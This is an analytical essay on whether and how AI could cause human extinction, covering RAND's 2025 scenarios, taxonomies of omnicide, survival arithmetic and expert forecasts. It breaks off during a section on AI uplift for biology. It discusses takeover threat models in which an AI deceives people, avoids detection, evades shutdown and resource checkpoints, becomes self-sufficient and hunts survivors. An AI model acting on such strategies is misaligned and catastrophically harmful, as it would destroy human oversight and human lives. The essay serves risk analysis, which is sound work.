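# How AI could cause human extinction, and whether it could do so without society's involvement

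## What would count as AI causing human extinction, and what would it mean to need society?

AI extinction risk is the possibility that the development or use of artificial intelligence (AI) leads to the death of every living human. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler wrote about machines dominating humanity, and the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener gave warnings in 1950 and 1960, according to Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The concern reached a wide public in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a brief statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority. Hundreds of scientists and public figures signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) calls the three most cited AI researchers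 in history.

Critch, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, wrote their taxonomy because so many people respond to the warning that AI could cause human extinction by asking "But how?" People who take the risk seriously have in mind scenarios as different as engineered pandemics, attacks on infrastructure, wars fought by machines, an AI that seizes power, and an economy that stops supporting people. Doubters often reply that every such scenario depends on people at some point, whether to build the AI, pay for it, or keep the power on. Whether this reply works depends on what "extinction" and "needing society" mean. Here, "society" means organized human activity, such as laboratories, factories, markets, governments, hired labour, shipping, and a working power grid. A few families living off the land after a disaster would not be a society in this sense.

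### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

People on both sides of the debate use terms for AI risk loosely. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that Bengio seemed to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" interchangeably, and that Aidan Gomez, a critic of the focus on extinction, did much the same with "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks".

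"Existential" causes most of the trouble. On the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which Kasirzadeh quotes, an existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses four broad approaches to defining the term, and equating it with human extinction is only one of them. A study of existential risk may therefore concern a future in which nobody dies early. "Catastrophic" sets a lower bar: Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses it for harm on the order of several million deaths, or severe disruption of the social and political order. Swoboda and colleagues settle the matter by reading "existential risk" as the risk of extinction, since most of the public argument is about that.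 This suits their purpose, but anyone asking how the last person dies needs finer distinctions:

- Human extinction is the death of every living human being, as distinct from the death of most of them.
- Civilizational collapse is the lasting loss of the institutions and industry that support large populations, with some people still alive.
- Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human influence over the future, whether or not people survive.

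Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, draw nearly the same three distinctions. They do not count a disaster that kills billions as extinction if anyone survives. If the survivors cannot have children, extinction occurs only when the last of them dies, and concluding that this will happen requires further assumptions about biology and whatever medicine remains. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, holds that catastrophes that cause extinction differ in kind, not only in degree, from those that do not. Torres also warns that "human extinction" has several meanings, which differ, for example, on whether humanity has ended if a biological or artificial successor carries on in its place. Under the definition above, humanity has ended if no human being is alive, even if such a successor exists.

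Evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for another. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that global disruption does not imply civilizational collapse, and that collapse does not imply extinction. They point out that people live in scattered places, that some rely on modern infrastructure far less than others, and that survival does not require every feature of modern civilization. An argument that AI could cause extinction by wrecking the world's institutions must therefore also explain what would eliminate the survivors. Something could also, in principle, kill everyone without a separate stage of collapse.

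Disempowerment is a separate question from how many people survive. People could be numerous, healthy and rich but have permanently lost any say in where civilization goes, and the survivors of an enormous disaster might keep full control of whatever they rebuild. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes an economy in which machines do most of the trading and consuming as a bleak future for many people but "not yet a global threat to human survival". It would become one only if the trend went much further, until autonomous companies could sustain and expand an economy without people, who would then have no bargaining power.

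The same separation appears in the arithmetic. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, write the probability p that a given risk causes extinction as a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe at all, g the chance that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. With invented figures of one in ten for c, one in ten for g and one in a thousand for e, the product is one in 100,000. New evidence that doubles c doubles the product, to one in 50,000. But that evidence doesn't help settle whether e should be one in a thousand or one in two, which changes the product by a factor of 500. Rodriguez, a researcher who studied civilizational collapse, considered only a conditional probability of this kind, the chance that a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction.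 She set aside the likelihood of the catastrophes that might cause one.

The product covers only deaths that result from a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki add a second term for existential outcomes that result from slow change without a catastrophe. They note that omitting this term means assuming it is zero.

### A pathway as a chain

A pathway is a chain of events from an AI system's development or use to extinction, every link of which must hold. The catastrophic version that Sienicki and Sienicki describe comes down to five links:

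1. Something starts a hazardous process. An AI system may depart from its designers' intentions, a person may use one to do harm, or an organization may deploy one carelessly.
2. The process has real-world effects, either through tools and machinery connected to the AI or through people who act on what it produces.
3. The effects spread to other sectors, regions or populations.
4. Intervention fails, and the damage reaches the scale of a civilization. Those who could act may notice too late or lack the authority, or they may stop one component and leave the rest running.
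5. Survival or recovery fails.

Each step from one link to the next needs its own argument. For example, mathematical models of interdependent networks show how failures can pass from one network to another. This is some evidence for the third link in real systems that resemble the models, but not evidence that everyone left without power would die. A high score on a test of scientific reasoning supports even less, perhaps part of the first link.

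Sienicki and Sienicki list barriers between the links of a pathway, including technical alignment (getting a system to respect its designers' aims), evaluation before release, containment, governance, intervention once harm begins, and preservation or recovery. A single barrier can break a pathway if it acts on the right mechanism in time. But several barriers that look separate may rely on the same communications or institutions and fail together, so counting them can mislead. Some pathways also bypass a barrier altogether. In misuse, where people use an AI system as a tool to cause harm, the system may follow its instructions perfectly, so alignment with the user's wishes offers no protection.

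The last barrier is stricter for extinction than for the other outcomes. A society that collapses can rebuild, sometimes generations later, but avoiding extinction requires some people to stay alive throughout.

Sienicki and Sienicki offer the sequence as an illustration. Stages can coincide, a pathway can start late in the chain, and the final outcome can come during the catastrophe instead of after it. They assign no probability to any link. They connect the pathways through a gap between what AI systems can do and what institutions can control, but acknowledge that this gap has no agreed unit. The scheme can therefore help check an argument for missing steps, but not estimate how likely those steps are. It also fits slow change poorly, so they draw a separate chain in which people hand over important decisions, gradually lose real influence, and lose the means of regaining it. That chain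 ends in disempowerment, and extending it to extinction requires another link in which people die.

### Ways of sorting the pathways

Chin reviews overviews that divide AI catastrophes into two, three, four and six categories, and finds the choice "fairly subjective". Chin instead describes each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intended the harm and whether a human or an AI caused it, and then traces its course from hazard to event to consequence. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is a model with the relevant capability, the event is a release, and the consequence is mass injury and loss of life. This pathway leads to a catastrophe but ends well short of human extinction.

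The simplest division is the one Swoboda and colleagues find in discussions of extinction, which generally focus either on accidents and misuse or on AI systems that adopt goals contrary to human interests. Misuse can do damage even if the system has no goals of its own. Scenarios of the second kind usually involve an AI at or above human level across most tasks, and they lead to loss of control, where AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people can no longer stop or correct them. If loss of control ends with AI systems holding effectively all power, it is an AI takeover.

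Some cases don't clearly fit either part. For example, a company may deploy an unsafe system because it expects its rivals to do so, even though nobody intends harm and the system hasn't turned against people. Sienicki and Sienicki cover such cases with three overlapping classes: AI-driven risk, where the system's own decisions do much of the harm; AI-enabled risk, where the system adds to what a harmful user can do; and sociotechnical risk, which arises from the way people, institutions and software interact. Kasirzadeh instead divides risks by how quickly they unfold. Decisive risk is an abrupt event on a huge scale, while accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger makes it collapse.

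Critch and Tsimerman classify omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, by who, if anyone, intended it. Their decision tree first separates unintentional omnicide, such as a machine economy crowding out farming, from intentional omnicide. It then divides the intentional cases by whether the intent belonged to a state, another human institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or the AI itself.

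These five classes are exhaustive because the killing was either intended or not, and any intent belonged either to an AI or to human beings, who act through states, through other institutions or as individuals. A reader who doubts that software can intend anything can still use the tree by moving the AI cases to the unintentional class. The classes can overlap, since a government and an AI might both want people dead. Critch and Tsimerman resolve this by going through the classes in order and choosing the first that fits, so that case counts as omnicide by a state.

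If a state sets out to destroy an enemy and the war kills nearly the whole species, Critch and Tsimerman count the result as intentional. They borrow from the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who tries to kill one person and kills another instead is still guilty of murder. Their intentional classes therefore include wars in which nobody meant to wipe out humanity.

This kind of exhaustiveness is easy to achieve. It ensures that every case has a category, but it doesn't show that any of the cases could happen, and the scenarios given for the categories are stories offered as possibilities. The tree also doesn't cover exactly the cases that count as extinction. "Almost all" includes disasters with survivors, and Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates.

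More important for the question about society, whoever intends the extinction may not be the one who supplies the means. In the story for the AI class, a robotics company provides the machines at a discount as a publicity stunt, an employee copies an AI company's code in exchange for cash, and a sizeable minority of humanity takes the AI's side in a war. The AI systems kill the remaining people only after building an economy that runs without humans. In the story for institutions, the killers are human, but their company owns robots that mine, manufacture and make more robots, so it needs relatively little from anyone outside. The AI systems in the first story therefore depend more on the rest of society than the human killers in the second do.

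### Where a pathway may need society

A pathway may need society at four places, its points of dependence, and the answer can differ from one to the next.

Origin is the need for people to build, direct or deploy the AI. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that all risks not from nature are "in some sense anthropogenic", and ask how many people it takes to set one off. They say a company or a military unit could set off some risks, while others require the activity of a major power's whole population, or the world's. They put the blurred boundary between few and many at around 100,000 to a million people.

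Means are the laboratories, factories, weapons, money and labour that turn a plan into physical harm. Sienicki and Sienicki answer the common objection that AI has no body by arguing that a robot body is only one channel of influence, alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organizations and human operators. That is a fair answer to the claim that a bodiless system can do no harm, but every channel on the list except the robot body currently depends on people or on things that people maintain.

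Spread covers the trade, travel, networks and shared systems that carry harm outward from where it begins. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that cascading harms, apart from escalating conflicts, normally grow without anyone deciding to help them. An epidemic is the usual example, but it still travels with people going to work or boarding a plane. A pathway can depend on society in this way without anyone's consent or knowledge.

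Upkeep, meaning the AI's own need for power, chips and repairs, matters only if the AI has to stay active. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that in a sufficiently vulnerable system, one action by the AI could start failures that then continue by themselves. They add that anyone who proposes such a case must specify the action, how it spreads and which barriers fail.

Resistance is what people and institutions do to stop a pathway, which has to overcome that resistance but doesn't need it. The same test of imagining the people gone applies here, since the pathway would stall if it depended on them and get easier if they were resisting it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three layers of defence (preventing a catastrophe, responding before it goes global, and being resilient enough that some people live through it), all of which are resistance in this sense.

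An AI's need for people is easy to confuse with people's ability to resist it, because people often resist by withholding something it needs. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a popular argument that humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it could stop a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every domain. People could decline to build it, keep control of the resources it runs on, stop short of a fully automated economy, refuse it access to weapons of mass destruction, or shut it down. In the first four cases, people withhold something the AI depends on them for, and they could no longer resist in that way if the dependence ended. Shutting the AI down is different because it doesn't require the AI to depend on the person who does it.

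Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists would stop it. They argue that it could earn money in financial markets, win people over, and gain unauthorized access. If one accepts their premise about its abilities, this is some reason to doubt that society could resist it, but a much weaker reason to think it could do without society. Even if it got everything it wanted by deception, it would still need people to deceive and people to sell it things.

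A pathway can depend on society at some points and not at others. If a group used an AI system to help plan an engineered pandemic, the pathway would depend on society at its origin, because people built the system and chose to misuse it. It would also depend on society for means, because carrying out the plan takes a laboratory, supplies and trained people, and for spread, because travellers carry the disease. It would not depend on society for upkeep, because once the disease was spreading, the outbreak would continue even if every data centre in the world shut down. A takeover by an AI that has to keep running is different, and upkeep may be its weakest point.

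### Three readings of the claim

"Extinction by AI requires society" can mean at least three things. Each needs different evidence, and an argument for one may not apply to the others.

On the origin reading, the claim is true because people build AI. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a similar claim, the Argument from Human Frailty, which holds that AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, ignorance or malice. They offer a counterexample in which several researchers work independently and sensibly, and the danger appears only when someone combines their results. A defender can reply that combining the results without due care was itself a failing. Swoboda and colleagues answer that if this reply is always available, the thesis becomes "trivially true" and uninformative, because any harm from any technology can be traced back to some human decision. The origin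 reading has the same weakness, since it holds for every pathway that involves AI and so doesn't distinguish pathways that would halt without power stations from those that would not.

On the present-day reading, AI needs society because machines currently rely on people for energy, chips, construction and repair. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues build on this in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. In a passage quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, they compare AI's dependence on humans to our dependence on oxygen-producing plants, and infer that a superintelligence would want to preserve us. They think a takeover would require a fully automated economy, which they consider a long way off. Whether machines still need people depends on the state of factories, robots and supply chains, so the claim can be true in one decade and false in a later one. To infer that we are safe, we must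 also assume that the AI understands its dependence and acts on it. The inference also has little bearing on a person who misuses an AI and does not care whether it survives.

The strongest reading is the in-principle one, that no pathway, with any technology, could lead to extinction unless society were still working at some point along the way. One sound counterexample would refute it. The obvious candidate involves self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems, with the machines they run, that could maintain and expand themselves if every human died. Another would be a single action that led to extinction without anyone doing anything further.

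The in-principle reading needs a starting point for the pathway to extinction. If the pathway starts with the first computer, then even a robot economy that no longer needs human labor depended on society to build its first factories, and the claim becomes the same as the origin reading. If it starts once those factories are running, society may have no part left to play. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of omnicide by AI, the AI systems need people only until their robots can run an economy alone.

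## How hard would it be to kill every human being?

Any pathway to human extinction must kill the last few survivors as well as the first few billion people. Humans have never gone extinct, so there are no past cases to study, but some enormous disasters have left many people alive. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90% of the Indigenous people of the Americas, whose descendants now number in the tens of millions. Disease rarely drives other species extinct either. It contributed to 3.7% of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

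Our ancestors' long survival suggests that natural hazards are unlikely to cause human extinction. In 2019 Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used the track record of the genus *Homo* to estimate that hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any given year, or less than about 1 in 8,700 over a century. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, has cautioned that the estimate does not account for the fragility of modern civilization, which could make a natural disaster worse now than in the past.

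The same record doesn't put a limit on the risk from dangers that people have only recently created. For these, researchers have usually found a credible way for billions of people to die, but no clear way for everyone to die. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill both judge the direct risk of extinction from climate change to be very low, although Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that scientists have barely explored the worst cases. Opinions on engineered pandemics differ more. Millett and Snyder-Beattie wrote in 2017 that the chance of extinction was extremely low, though they didn't rule it out. Ord put it as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century. Combinations of disasters may be more dangerous than any single one, because a society still recovering from one disaster has fewer resources to deal with the next.

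### RAND's search for a scenario

In May 2025 RAND, an American research organization, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. It examines whether AI could kill everyone, which these hazards probably could not. As Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the researchers' hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed.

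They took three dangers that people commonly regard as existential (nuclear war, pathogens and climate change) and worked out how an AI might use each to kill everybody. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction, however many people died in it. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, and left aside whether it would ever try.

This gave the team a clear target, but "conclusively" is a demanding standard. A scenario could be possible, or even fairly likely, without meeting it. Three cases also can't cover every method an AI might find.

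**Nuclear weapons.** Vermeer and his colleagues supposed that an AI could somehow launch all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. They concluded that the explosions, fallout and resulting nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. People live in too many places for the weapons to target them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. Even strikes on the places with the most flammable material would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team as saying they "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints". This was their firmest conclusion, though it relies partly on models of nuclear winter, which climate scientists dispute.

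The RAND team were less reassuring about pathogens. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave a large population, but the team thought that engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they reached, and that an AI could help them reach most of the world quickly. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening. An AI would have to find those communities and kill the people in them while the workers who kept its power and data centres running were also dying. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out. Their reasoning about survivors does not settle whether AI systems give anyone this sort of ability in biology.

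**Deliberate warming of the climate.** Industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of them would make all of Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team thought an AI that only sped up ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people would move to places that remained habitable, if necessary near the poles.

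The sceptics did find a scenario of sorts, but The Sociable also quotes their admission that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect". The climate case is better evidence that some physical process could kill everyone than that AI makes such a process more likely. Production on the scale required would also be hard to conceal. Vermeer compares the quantity needed with the world's annual output of plastic. Whoever attempted it would need factories, raw materials, energy and a workforce, and would have to evade international monitoring for as long as production lasted.

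### What an AI would need

From the three cases, Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause human extinction. Each capability bears on a different part of the question of whether an AI could do so without society's involvement.

| Capability | Where it touches society |
|---|---|
| An objective of causing human extinction | Origin: people build, train or direct the AI that has the objective |
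| Control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants | Means |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection | Means, as far as people supply labour; avoiding detection is a way of overcoming resistance |
| The ability to keep operating without human maintainers | Upkeep |

The list omits spread, although the pathogen case depends on it. Once people stopped travelling, the attacker would have to carry the disease onward with machines or hired people. A pathway that relies on spread at first can therefore end up needing much greater means, just when society is least able to provide them.

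The first capability is less restrictive than it looks. Vermeer thinks developers could plausibly create an AI with all four, "perhaps even unintentionally". In cases of misuse, a person could supply the objective. The report allows for this by saying that extinction would not be plausible in its three scenarios unless "an actor" was seeking it, but it does not extend that claim to every scenario. An AI that transformed the environment for some other purpose could in principle kill the people living in it without wanting them dead.

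The fourth capability, survival without human maintainers, is in some tension with the climate case. Vermeer includes it because society would start to collapse before everyone was dead, so the AI would have to keep operating to kill the survivors. That makes sense for a pandemic with isolated survivors. But if the gases persist for centuries and are plentiful enough to make the whole planet uninhabitable, it is hard to see what further action the AI would need to take. The minimum requirements that The Sociable lists for the climate case also leave out this capability. They are an extinction objective, the ability to organize large-scale chemical manufacturing, and the ability to hide what is going on.

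If that is right, the AI would rely heavily on society for the means to kill everyone, but would not need society to keep it running afterwards. It could stop working the day after the last release and people would still die out, as long as nobody could undo the damage or shelter from it indefinitely. This does not make the scenario likely, but it means that AI's dependence on people to maintain it is not a complete answer to the risk of extinction.

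### The arithmetic of survival

The world has about 8.2 billion people. If something killed 99.99% of them, the number left would be:

8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000

Vermeer writes in Scientific American that even "a few thousand people" could eventually revive the species. A disaster that killed 9,999 of every 10,000 people would leave about 820,000 survivors, which on that view is more than a hundred times as many as humanity needs to recover. Killing all of them would take six more tenfold reductions, each among people who had survived everything before it.

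The total of 820,000 is a little misleading, because survivors would have to find each other. If deaths were random, a city of a million people would have about 100 survivors, and a village of 500 would most likely have none. Many survivors would be alone or in tiny groups, without power, medicine or much knowledge of farming. A community of a few thousand that the disaster had missed, living together on an island with food and children, would have much better prospects than the same number of people spread across a continent.

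The figure of a few thousand survivors is also a judgement about how many would be enough to recover. Smaller groups might recover with luck, and larger ones might fail. RAND researchers warn that a reduced population would be much more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even while a viable population was still alive.

It may be more realistic to count communities than individuals. Suppose that 100 isolated communities exist when disaster strikes and that each has only a 5% chance of surviving it. These figures are invented, and 5% is meant to be pessimistic. If the communities' fates are independent, meaning that what happens to one tells us nothing about what happens to another, the chance that none survives is:

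0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6%

On average, five communities would survive. This calculation supports the intuition that humanity is hard to kill, because it shows that the species can be very likely to survive even when each community is very likely to die.

This result depends almost entirely on the communities' chances of survival being independent. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the disaster leaves nowhere on Earth habitable and kills every community, and a 50% chance that it is milder and leaves each community a 10% chance of surviving. Each community's overall chance of survival is still 5%. But the chance that none survives is now just over 50%, more than 80 times as high as before, because in half of the cases they all die together.

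A climate too hot for people to survive anywhere would threaten every community at once, so a thousand remote communities would be little better protected than ten. A larger number would help more against a pathogen, because distance and quarantine give each community some separate protection.

An adversary breaks the assumption in another way. Natural disasters don't search for survivors, and a remote community's 5% chance of surviving depends partly on nobody having a reason to go there. If an adversary searches for these communities and cuts each one's chance from 5% to 0.5%, the probability that none survives rises from 0.6% to about 61%. An adversary can also learn from one community how to find the next, and can combine methods. The RAND report notes that a pathogen might not have to be so lethal if a different kind of attack then targeted the people it missed.

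The main reason for treating AI differently from an asteroid is that AI could hunt for survivors, and this applies equally to a human group with the same aim. But the hunt would require sensors, vehicles, fuel and either people or robots, all kept available after most of the world's workforce has died. The more a scenario relies on an adversary to kill the survivors, the more it depends on the adversary having these resources and being able to maintain them.

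### An AI with no deadline

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, accepts that killing everyone directly is difficult but argues that an AI could take control first. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people, or roughly one in 8,000, and led the country to surrender. An AI might need even less force if it could manipulate people's beliefs or hire them to do what it needed. Once in control, it could cause extinction, "if desired", by any means and "over any timespan".

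A comment defending the reply goes further, arguing that an AI that had permanently taken control would have billions of years to carry out whatever plan it liked.

The point about time is a good one, because a small, steady danger can eventually kill everyone even if a single catastrophe would not, and RAND's calculations mostly concern single catastrophes. Suppose again that there are 100 isolated communities, and that each year an AI has a 1% chance of finding and destroying any given one. After a century, about 37 would remain. After a thousand years, each would have roughly a 1 in 23,000 chance of having survived, and the chance that any survived would be about 0.4%. Humans would do better than this if they founded new communities faster than the AI destroyed old ones, which is why control matters so much to the argument.

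"No deadline" is true only of an AI that can keep itself running. An AI that ruled the world through human engineers, miners and power-station workers could not kill them all without soon losing its power and spare parts. It would then have only as long as its equipment lasted. To escape that deadline, it would first have to become self-sufficient, which is the fourth capability on RAND's list. Taking control might well make that easier, since the AI could order people to build the machines that would replace them. But it would then be relying on society's resources on an enormous scale until it could do without them.

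The Rotterdam example shows the same dependence. The German occupiers did not have to kill many Dutch people partly because they wanted a working country, and they governed it largely through its existing officials. Surrender lets a conqueror use a society but does not remove the need for one. The example also favours the Observatory in one respect. The occupation ended because foreign armies defeated Germany, and an AI that controlled the whole world would face no foreign armies.

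The words "if desired" also leave open why an AI would want to kill everyone. People who could no longer resist would pose little threat to it, so it would need some other reason to kill them, or be indifferent to the fact that something it was doing killed them. The Observatory has given a reason to think that the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call *e*, is higher for an AI takeover than for a war or a pandemic, but no reason to think that it is close to one.

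The Observatory also objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate, and doubts that three researchers can predict the plans of something far cleverer than they are. These criticisms are fair, so RAND's failure to find a conclusive scenario is weak evidence that none exists. But one reader answered that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the natural way to refute RAND would be to describe a strategy that worked. The Observatory's reply doesn't describe one in detail. The same reader accused the Observatory of shifting the argument from extinction to loss of control.

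The second criticism, from the Observatory, is that RAND's pathogen case requires capable robots to be widespread when an AI could pay or trick people into doing the work. It probably could in the early stages. RAND assumes as much in its third capability, and Vermeer's team also considered an AI that relied on human assistance. But human workers would be less useful at the end, when the remaining task is to reach the last isolated communities and the workers themselves would be among the last humans.

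### What forecasters and experts expect

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 subject experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, to estimate the chances of various disasters by 2100 and try to persuade one another. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction, from any cause. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

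Experts and superforecasters both evidently expected most catastrophes to leave survivors. Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe suggests that experts thought about three in ten catastrophes would end in extinction, and superforecasters about one in nine, although a ratio of medians isn't a proper conditional probability.

In the tournament, "extinction" meant a world population below 5,000. This is looser than literal extinction, since a population of 4,000 would count as extinct but could revive the species on Vermeer's estimate. Still, 99.99% mortality would leave 820,000 people, and more than 99% of them would also have to die to meet the tournament's definition. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why even this is very hard to bring about. People in bunkers or on remote islands would survive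 the blasts of a nuclear war and probably the nuclear winter after it, and the worst pandemic might miss some islands or an uncontacted tribe in the Amazon.

The participants thought AI was more likely than anything else to kill everyone. The blog's author suggests this may be because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors. Participants who doubted that it would do so argued that the logistics would be extremely difficult, and that an AI would have little incentive to make the great effort needed to kill the millions of people who live in very remote places.

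The argument about cost is strong for an AI that only wants people out of its way. It doesn't apply to an AI whose goal is extinction, or to a person using an AI for that purpose, because that goal requires killing the remote survivors. It also doesn't apply to a process that kills remote people as a side effect. The cost would fall as robots became cheaper and more numerous, so an estimate based on it depends on how cheap and numerous the forecaster assumes robots will be.

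Superforecasters put the probability of extinction caused by AI in particular at 0.4%, and AI specialists put it at 3%. A *Lancet* commission on threats to health repeated these figures in its October 2026 report (Anderson, 2026, *Is The World Ending?*). The commission singled out two threats as having "extinction potential" (quoted in Dockrill, 2026, *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*): nuclear conflict followed by famine, and malicious AI, including its use to create biological weapons. It considered both improbable.

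The commission's use of the figures shows that dozens of health researchers think the possibility deserves attention, but the commission made no new forecast. The tournament's participants made their estimates before the public release of ChatGPT, and they estimated the chance of extinction by AI in general, which is broader than malicious use. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the participants' answers to 38 shorter-term questions with what had happened by mid-2025, and finds that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. Their track record therefore gives no clear reason to prefer 0.4% to 3%, and accuracy about the next three years is a limited guide to accuracy about 2100.

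Others give much higher numbers, though often for different events. *The Extinction Tournament* gives its author's earlier estimate of a 33% chance of extinction by AI, and contrasts the superforecasters' total of 1% with a 16% chance of extinction that it attributes to Ord. But Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues (2024) also combined extinction with other outcomes. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or an equivalently bad outcome", or something similar, so the survey doesn't show how many gave that chance to extinction alone.

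A newer survey is even less relevant to the question. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, over three rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that if business continued as usual, the experts saw a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years from 18 of the 24. These estimates are less alarming than they sound beside the tournament's figures, because the survey used a broad definition of catastrophe. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a summary of the work, defines a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization.

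A million deaths is about 0.01% of the world's population, and a financial loss could meet the definition without killing anyone. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) charts the results as 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, and 12.8% for false information. Few of the experts can have meant that false information had a one in eight chance of causing human extinction by 2030. The survey is useful evidence about *c*, the chance of a catastrophe of some kind, but almost none about *e*.

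In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Anderson notes that this is over three times what the tournament's AI specialists gave for the rest of the century. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of "doom", which can also mean collapse or loss of control, at between 10% and 20%. But he told CNN in August 2026, in remarks that Scribner quotes, that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

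## Could someone use AI to cause a pandemic that nobody survives?

RAND's researchers could not say whether a pathogen was a likely extinction threat. They were asking about the end of the path to extinction, when almost everyone is already dead. Most research on AI and biology is about the start of that path, especially whether a chatbot can help people do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

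In the usual version of this pathway, a person, group or government uses an AI system to help make a dangerous disease. Eight things then have to go right for the attacker.

| Stage | What AI might change | Which part of society the stage relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Little, unless the AI itself has the aim | Whoever forms the aim, and whoever built the AI |
| Knowledge | Finding, explaining and combining published science; proposing new designs | Published research and the companies that run the models |
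| Materials and facilities | Planning, but AI cannot supply the goods | Suppliers, laboratories, transport and power |
| Practical skill | Coaching and troubleshooting, and perhaps automated laboratories later | Teachers, colleagues and technicians |
| Release | Planning | Access to other people |
| Spread | Very little once an outbreak is under way | Travel, trade and dense settlement |
| Failed public response | Confusing the public, or helping health agencies respond faster | None; health services are resistance here |
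| No survivors | Locating isolated communities | Vehicles, fuel, and machines or hired people |

An attacker has to get through every stage, so help with just one has a limited effect. If half of all attackers would get past a stage anyway, perfect help with it can at most double the chance that the whole attempt works. If only one in a hundred would, perfect help could multiply the chance by a hundred. How useful AI is to an attacker therefore depends on which stages are hard, and people who study biological weapons disagree about that.

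### How much AI helps in the laboratory

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the added chance of success that an AI system gives someone attempting a task, compared with other tools. The uplift is large on computer-based tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, with novices who had only the internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

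One widely used test covers how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. According to *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026), leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%. The novices would have scored higher if they had let the model answer every question, so they evidently weren't using it well.

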